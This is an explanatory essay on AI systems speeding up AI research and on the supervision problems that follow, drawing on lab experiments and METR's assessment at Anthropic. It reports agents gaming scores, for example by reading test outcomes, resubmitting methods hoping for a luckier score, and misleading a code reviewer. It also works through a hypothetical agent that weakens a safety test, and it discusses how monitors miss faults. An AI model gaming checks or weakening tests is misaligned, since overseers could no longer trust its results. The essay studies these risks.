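A spurt could still cause trouble for supervisors. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than in research taste or vision. A company could then get much better at building models but not at judging whether it should build them.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help to improve themselves, but he expects losses at every step to make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, but building a leading model means improving many qualities at once without making others worse. Lambert thinks this depends on the intuition of a few very good researchers.

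He also expects each additional agent to contribute less than the last, because similar models produce similar ideas and people have to direct the agents. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. People will also go on arguing over who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

Lambert's first point is the most likely of these to remain true, because the others partly assume that people will continue to direct the agents and allocate the chips, and a company can change that. He predicts that AI models will also run out of good tasks to assign, but this is a guess about future models.

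Human supervision is one of the slow parts. If people spend the two remaining weeks of the ten-week project reading code and approving results, the company can't make the project more than five times faster unless it supervises less or supervises faster. A company in a race has a reason to do one or the other, even if everyone there thinks supervision is important.

### How much supervision the work needs

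Chan and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Oversight demand is how much supervision the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much the company could provide with its staff, expertise and tools. Oversight achieved is how much it actually provides, which may be less than its capacity because supervision takes money and time. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and oversight achieved.

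Automation changes all three, and some of the changes help. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would be unlikely to accept. If agents write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time to check results. More capable agents might also make fewer mistakes than people, so their work might need less checking.

Other changes widen the gap. As the work to review grows, the company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. Each decision also matters more if the next model is a bigger leap than the last. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may use the time they save to make models more capable, which creates more work to supervise.

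They leave open which side will win and propose ways to measure it. The growth models suggest a partial answer. In a loop that feeds itself, the amount of AI work grows with the loop, while human attention grows only when the company hires. Unless automated tools make up the difference, the gap between AI work and human attention widens fastest when the loop grows fastest, which is the outcome investors hope for.

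Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents 24 hours a day and has 1,000 employees who each spend six hours a day reviewing the agents' work. Each day, the agents work 720,000 hours and the employees review for 6,000, so each hour of agent work gets an average of 30 seconds of human review. If the number of agents doubles and the staff stays the same, the average falls to 15 seconds.

Supervision by exception makes this look much better. If an automatic monitor clears 99% of the work, reviewers can spend 50 minutes on each remaining agent-hour. But suppose that one agent-hour in a thousand contains a serious fault and the monitor flags 90% of those. Then 72 of the 720 faults each day pass without human review, however carefully the reviewers check the flagged cases.

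### Whether understanding has a threshold

A reviewer's attention helps only if she understands what she sees. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) claim in *Position* that below a certain level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, supervision continues formally but no longer works. Bodkin and colleagues base their proposed audits on this claim.

A person can be above the threshold even if they can't do the work unaided. A software developer, for example, doesn't have to remember a programming language's syntax, but she needs to know which conditions the system must always meet, how it can fail and why its designers built it as they did.

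Lin and colleagues argue that people can fall below the threshold without noticing. Normally, AI makes up for whatever they have forgotten, so the tests pass and the work gets done. But when something unusual happens, they have to work out which assumption failed and how the system responded. More accurate AI might make this worse, because people who rarely see failures get little practice handling them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) likewise argues that better AI can weaken supervision, because people hand over more of the work that kept their judgement sharp.

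People plausibly lose skills they don't use. Lin and colleagues make the further claim of a sudden collapse, which they support with reasoning rather than measurement. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a programming library that was new to them. Such an experiment can reveal a loss of understanding but not a point at which supervision stops working.

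The decline could be steep even without a threshold. Suppose that tracing a fault means following it through ten parts of a system, and that the team has to understand every one of them. If it has a 95% chance of understanding any given part, it can trace the fault about 60% of the time. If that chance falls to 80%, it can do so only 11% of the time, even though it would still seem to know most of its system. These numbers are illustrative and treat the ten parts as independent. For a company, whether a threshold exists matters mainly when it has to choose a pass mark. If there is no natural threshold, the pass mark is a judgement about how much risk to accept.

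### How faults could pass from one model to the next

Suppose an agent helping to build the next model changes a safety test so that the test misses one kind of bad behaviour. Training happens to produce some of that behaviour, and the weakened test doesn't reveal it. The new model then helps to write the training data and tests for its own successor. The fault can spread this way without any model planning it. If each test compares a model only with the one before, a series of small changes may never look alarming.

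In the simplest calculation, each generation has a 10% chance of passing on a fault that nobody notices. If the generations are independent, the chance that ten in a row pass on no such fault is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one is about 65%. A faster loop reaches the tenth generation sooner, so a risk that seems tolerable for each model could become large within a few years.

The risks in different generations may not be independent, and the total could then be higher or lower. If all the risk comes from one shared blind spot, such as a flaw in a monitor that every generation uses, then either every generation has the fault or none does, so the chance of at least one fault stays at 10%, but the bad case is much worse. If people learn from each round and the risk starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total is 19%. If supervisors instead understand less each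 time and the risk rises by two percentage points per generation, the total reaches 88%.

The calculation also counts faults that somebody later repairs. Suppose that each new generation has a 50% chance of removing a fault it inherited. The chance that the tenth model has a fault is then about 17%, even though the chance that one appeared at some point is still 65%. So the argument that misalignment compounds depends on faults being hard to find and remove. That is more likely if a misaligned model hides its faults or helps to design the tests for them.

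*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that problems can build up over rounds. Its experiments repeatedly trained models on their own outputs, a method called self-distillation. The models became misaligned over successive rounds, even though they were aligned at the start and the outputs were safe. A safety test of the first model would not have revealed the problem.

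The experiments covered two families of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers had only an initial hypothesis about the cause. They had not yet tested whether this also happens when each round selects for better coding, which would be closer to what companies want. Training a new model from scratch on a large body of text also removes some of the ways a fault could pass from one model to the next. The results show that misalignment can accumulate without bad data, but they don't support the 10% in the calculation above.

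*SAHOO* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. Its Goal Drift Index tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a model's outputs as the model improves itself, and the method also sets constraints that no improvement may break. On three types of benchmark task, models got better while their alignment stayed stable by these measures. The paper leaves the index's resistance to deliberate evasion for future work, so the result is better evidence about accidental drift than about a model that hides what it is doing.

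### Whether better models make better supervisors

AI companies could reply that if models get better at research, they should also get better at checking it. An AI reviewer can read all of the code that people no longer have time for, and it costs little to run. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that such tools will do the job better than people. They compare this to programming languages, which let developers write far more complex software than they could by writing each chip instruction themselves, and the software still does roughly what they intend.

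This reply is strongest for accidental mistakes. In the illustrative company above, a monitor that flags 99% of the faults instead of 90% would miss about 7 a day instead of 72. But agents that become ten times as productive might also produce ten times as many faults, which would bring the number back to 72. To keep reducing the number of missed faults, the supervisor has to improve faster than the work grows.

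A second AI also adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they miss the same faults. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the company's Astra model produces. Two copies of one model are about the least independent reviewers a company could use. A different model might help, though probably less than one would hope if its developers trained it on similar data.

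*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models people who use AI advice. People in the model often fail to notice that the AI is repeating what they already know, so they treat its agreement as new evidence. When the AI's information overlaps heavily with the person's, its help adds little. Beyond a certain level of capability, the AI makes better decisions alone than a person does with its help. This result weakens the case for keeping people involved for the sake of accuracy, but it doesn't address a supervisor's other job of noticing when the AI is pursuing the wrong aim.

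Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues report progress in limited settings, but they know of no documented case of a frontier lab using these methods in production. Anthropic acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, and that monitoring would matter much more if models could build their own successors.

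The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has a more basic objection to handing alignment research over to AI completely. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) calls fully automated alignment research almost a contradiction in terms, because somebody has to align the AI that does the research. That would be the last alignment work people did, and no later human check would catch their mistakes. Conitzer doesn't object to some help from AI, and he thinks an automated process would be better than nothing if RSI went ahead anyway.

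Better models therefore make better supervisors in the sense that they extend what people can check, as long as people can still test the AI supervisor against something they understand, such as faults they planted themselves. Once nobody can do that, the claim that supervision is improving depends on reports from the system being supervised.

### Conitzer's game

A company could wait if the risks are this uncertain, and Conitzer uses game theory to work out when waiting makes sense if somebody else might not wait. His game has two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI but can't control what the other does. A player who starts gains 1, and the other player gains nothing from that start. Each start also causes both players the same expected damage, r. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoff.

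| | The other starts RSI | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start RSI | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You hold back | −r | 0 |

Starting adds 1 − r to a player's own payoff, whatever the other player does. If r is 1/4, both players start and each ends up with 1/2, compared with 0 if neither had started. If r is 3/4, each player still does better by starting, but both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both, and it occurs only when r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is 3/2, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so neither should start, even if the other does.

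In the model so far, two starts cause twice the damage of one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which RSI either ends in disaster for everybody or doesn't, no matter how many players start it. The damage is then r whether one player starts or both do.

| | The other starts RSI | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start RSI | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| You hold back | −r | 0 |

With r at 3/2, this game has two stable outcomes. If both players hold back, neither gains by starting. If both start, each gets −1/2, but a player who holds back alone gets −3/2, because it loses the benefit while still facing the danger. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. It matches the argument that a company might as well build dangerous AI because its rivals will do so anyway.

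Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that may be so flammable that one candle would burn it down. If one neighbour lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. It would still be absurd for both to end up lighting them, and Conitzer suggests that habit is the best explanation. The neighbours used to light tiny candles, which never did any harm, and they carried on when the shops had only large ones. AI companies may similarly expect everybody to push ahead because everybody always has.

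The outcome depends on how much the players trust each other. With r at 3/2, a player should hold back only if they think the chance that the other will start is below one in three. A player who puts the chance at 50% should start, even though both would prefer that neither did. This is why verification is so important to Anthropic's offer to slow down if its competitors verifiably do the same.

Verification works only if the players roughly agree about the risk. At an October event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants had fundamentally different outcomes in mind. In the flammable-house game, a player who believes r is below 1 will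 start no matter what the other does. A more cautious player who knows this does better by starting too, even if she believes r is 3/2.

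## What controlled experiments show AI can do without people

The arguments about the loop all depend on how much research AI can do by itself. Researchers can measure this in experiments on tasks small enough to run in a laboratory. These experiments show that AI can already run a simple improvement loop without people. A program proposes a change, an automatic scorer tests it, and the program keeps what works, then repeats the process.

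### Two loops that work

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up Gemini's training, runs such a loop. A user starts it with a working program and a scoring function, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a number (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve puts some earlier programs from its database in a prompt with their scores, and Gemini models reply with edits to the code. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, scores the new program and adds it to the database for later rounds. It can run easy tests before hard ones, so that bad ideas use little computing power.

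The 1% gain in Gemini's training came from a better rule that AlphaEvolve found for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces. With it, that part of the code ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had designed. Another AlphaEvolve rule, for assigning jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power that would otherwise go unused. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

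People chose these goals and supplied the scorers. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised how to formulate them. People could also read the results. The job-assignment rule is a few lines of code, and Google preferred AlphaEvolve to another AI method partly because engineers can understand and debug such a rule. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that an improvement took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

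AlphaEvolve mostly works on other programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

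The system starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs from its own test, proposes a feature it lacks and adds that feature to its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Even an agent that scored worse than its parent is kept, because a later version may build on it.

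After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of making changes to existing software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes and never improved itself. Its gains soon tapered off, which is good evidence that the self-improvement mattered. The changes also helped when the agents ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

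These early results come from models that are now old. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the scores come from at most 200 of the benchmark's tasks. People chose the benchmarks and wrote the rule for picking agents, and the system could not change either. The system improved only the tools and working methods around a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tests is better at improving itself.

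Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, *Hyperagents*, that can also edit its own procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published a year after the system's launch, describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find a better way of managing temporary data storage, a job that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own claims, and it gives few details of how it measured them.

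People still do much of the setup for the loop. In later mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, the scorer is "typically provided by the user", according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

### Agents with a score to raise

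Anthropic has tested whether agents can do alignment research by themselves. It gave them a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than them. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from these labels. A good training method makes the stronger model perform better than the weak one.

The score is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model gets 60% of cases right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it learned from correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so it scores 0.75.

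In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a task that involved judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, but all nine shared their findings and code. The agents reached a score of 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

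The comparison is biased towards the agents. They worked for a total of 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so their best score is partly due to luck.

The methods had mixed results when tested elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method worked on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Anthropic may therefore never have tested the best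 method at that scale.

People also helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine the inside of a model. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and achieved a little under three times the human score instead of four times. This supports Nathan Lambert's argument that adding more copies of a model brings diminishing returns, although a few vague directions were enough to reduce the problem.

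In a larger study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix ten known faults in small models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score.

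Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring a benchmark. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

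For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get there. According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the distance on deception, while people closed 20%.

But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and had no chance to improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some of the agents' lead is measurement error, because the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and a typical error was 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. An error of that size could not explain the 65-point gap, but the chance to learn from earlier attempts might explain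 much of it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either.

Running the agents was also cheap. At Chen and colleagues' rate of about $4 an hour for running the model, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Even if people would do as well with 150 attempts, few laboratories would pay for that many.

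The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In 30 more runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But all of the agents still drew on human research through a survey of the published literature, and 98% of their methods for stopping a model from agreeing with mistaken users built on an approach published in 2023.

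In a part of the study that was closer to what a company would do, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the result doesn't show that it could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

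Both studies involved Anthropic researchers and Anthropic models, but other groups have found similar gains. Zheng and colleagues' ReSI system automatically found training methods that cut the average success rate of one type of attack from 86% to 31% across four models, although the training had not included that type of attack.

Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up code for training an AI model. They made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Newer models are much better at this task, but that doesn't mean Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times faster, because code that can be sped up that much was very inefficient to begin with. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup on code that Google's experts had already tuned.

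### Agents with an open question

Much research cannot be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

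For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. One researcher called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

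The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original researchers.

The agents were much worse at deciding what to do next. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when those tests failed. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviews identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

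The sample was only two papers, and no human group had the same six days for comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But the automated reviewers had no such stake and criticised many of the same things, so it is less likely that the human graders were simply biased. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some.

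Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers that were submitted to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Such results are limited evidence of what AI can do, partly because peer review is inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference sent submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

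Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of research taste by trying a huge number of ideas. That works when a score can pick out the good ones. Without a reliable score, an agent with 150 ideas needs the judgement to choose between them, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked.

### How agents game a score

Agents can cheat on the same scores that let them work without people. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. In a coding task, an agent had to get a model to predict whether code was correct, but the agent ran the code against tests and read off the answers. Both tricks produced right answers but didn't show how to supervise a smarter model.

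Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but had less success making cheating harder. Limiting how often agents could submit answers worked only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and kept cheating.

Chen and colleagues expected cheating, so they hid the test examples from their agents and required an automatic monitor to approve each method's code before training. Afterwards, they scanned the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent justified this by writing that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more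 than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, so the true share could be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the confirmation was not independent. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

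Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their open-ended projects. The agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support and reported dull negative results instead. This may be because the agents had no precise score to raise, although a handful of runs is too few to establish that.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Google DeepMind ran a simulated mathematics conference with 100 agents, and a false way of earning credit spread among them. Agents complained in time, and their complaints contained the information a supervisor needed, but people read them only afterwards.

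Better protection against cheating would not prevent honest mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no agent sabotages it. Some of the tasks are "fuzzy", meaning that their results are hard to judge, and people and agents could miss the same errors. A company would then wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and the experiments with automatic scores can't test it because Anthropic chose problems for them where success was easy to measure.

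### From the laboratory to a company

In every experiment, people did some of the work before the agents started, and sometimes during the run.

| Experiment | What people supplied | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The goal, a starting program and the scorer | Wrote, tested and selected new versions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The benchmarks, a fixed model and the rule for picking agents | Rewrote the agent's tools and working methods |
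| Weak-to-strong supervision | The problem, the data, the scorer and vague starting directions | Invented, ran and compared training methods |
| Ten alignment faults | The list of faults, the benchmarks and the rules against cheating | Surveyed the literature, then proposed and tested fixes |
| Two open-ended papers | The question, the budget, a 24-hour extension and a request for clearer writing | Everything from the literature review to the finished paper |

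A company also has to decide which problems matter and how to recognise success, and most of those decisions have already been made when a laboratory task begins. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much consists of raising a well-defined score. If most of it is raising scores, agents may soon be able to do a large part of a company's research, but if progress depends mainly on choosing the right questions, the same agents would be far less useful on their own.

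Laboratory tasks also leave out how projects affect each other. An agent that speeds up one piece of training code in a sandbox doesn't have to avoid breaking another team's experiment or compete with that team for chips. Its success therefore can't show how much faster the whole company improves its models. That has to be measured inside the company.

Another difference is that each idea took Chen and colleagues' agents about half an hour to train, so they could try hundreds. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and fixes for those would take much longer to test. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

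## What measurements inside AI companies show

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI now does. The figures count lines of code, rated tasks, running agents or hours of work, and none directly measures how much faster the companies' models are improving. In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to find that out.

### What the companies count

Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But this share doesn't show how much work people have stopped doing, because the amount of code merged per engineer has grown eightfold since 2024. If people still write a fifth of the code, each engineer writes 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024.

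Counts of lines of code also don't show how the code was written. An Anthropic timeline describes staff copying short snippets from a chatbot in 2023, then using agents that edited whole files, and now using agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Engineers at least see the snippets they copy, but they may never see code that one agent gets from another.

Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring what work people have handed over to AI. The share of research that Claude "leads", which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used Claude models to make these ratings of Claude's own work.

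Even a fair grader could produce such a jump, because a task counts toward the 26% only once it reaches level 4. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the company's research up to it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Six months of steep growth is weak evidence for this, especially if the company handed over the easiest tasks first.

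Anthropic also runs about 30,000 agents at once. Like a headcount of employees, this number measures how much labour the company uses but not what that labour achieves. It includes agents that are checking other agents' work and agents that are stuck.

At OpenAI, which announced its "research intern" in September, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents completed an even smaller share of all such tasks without help. If 70% of the tasks succeeded, for example, that share would be below 35%.

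### Why code and self-reports overstate progress

Eight times as much code means less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job and the average line is less useful than before. When code takes less effort to write, engineers also write things they would once have skipped, and an agent may use 50 lines where a careful person would use 20.

In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's figure has the advantage of counting only code that the company accepted, but the company may have become less strict as it began accepting eight times as much.

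Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of an individual Anthropic researcher, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. In a common economic model, if coding accounts for a third of a researcher's contribution and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies her output by the cube root of eight, which is two. If coding accounts for half, her output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

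Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion. He also notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person has. Even if he is right about individual researchers, their company's models would not necessarily improve twice as fast, because researchers also wait for experiments and compete for chips.

In a 2025 trial, METR found problems with asking people how much AI helps them. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

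The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

Those models are now very old, and the developers knew their projects unusually well, so we can infer almost nothing from the 19% about Claude's value to Anthropic in late 2026. The gap between people's estimates and the measured times is still relevant, because most reports of large gains from AI rely on such estimates.

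METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but by then developers expected more from AI and some were less willing to work without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. The most active users of AI were probably missing from the sample, and participants held back some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) therefore thinks its new estimate is likely to be a lower bound. Finding a comparison group that will work without AI gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

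Surveys don't have this problem, and a careful survey can distinguish speed from value. METR (2026) asked technical workers about the two separately. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken her ten. She has worked ten times faster, but if she would never have spent ten hours on a dashboard, the company has not gained ten hours' worth of work. Questions about speed can also miss some gains, such as when AI lets people take on more valuable tasks.

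The survey covered 349 workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt even that.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examines whether the company's models are improving faster than they used to, how much of any change is due to AI, and whether anything is likely to stop it.

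METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a person-year in total. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

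Anthropic let METR see extensive internal information, including test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, spending on agents and internal surveys, according to a list from METR that thezvi quotes. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

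METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

A doubling is more surprising than it may sound. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, explains that improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on larger training runs, so a company would probably have to increase its other inputs dramatically to speed up as a whole. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe the doubling had happened.

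### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this is needed because no single test works for long. A test that was hard in 2024 may be so easy by 2026 that every new model gets nearly full marks, and a test made for 2026 models would have been far too hard for the 2024 models.

Epoch AI's index can compare models that took different tests because it estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. Suppose models A and B both take an easy test, and B and C both take a hard one. B's results show how much harder the second test is, so the index can compare A with C. Enough overlapping tests put every model on one scale, and the slope of the scores over time measures how fast models are improving.

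METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects only chance variation in the data under METR's chosen method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so outsiders have more reason for doubt than the confidence interval alone gives them.

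The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's document on that model's capabilities and risks, put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's later estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. As thezvi points out, somebody who looks only at public models could easily conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

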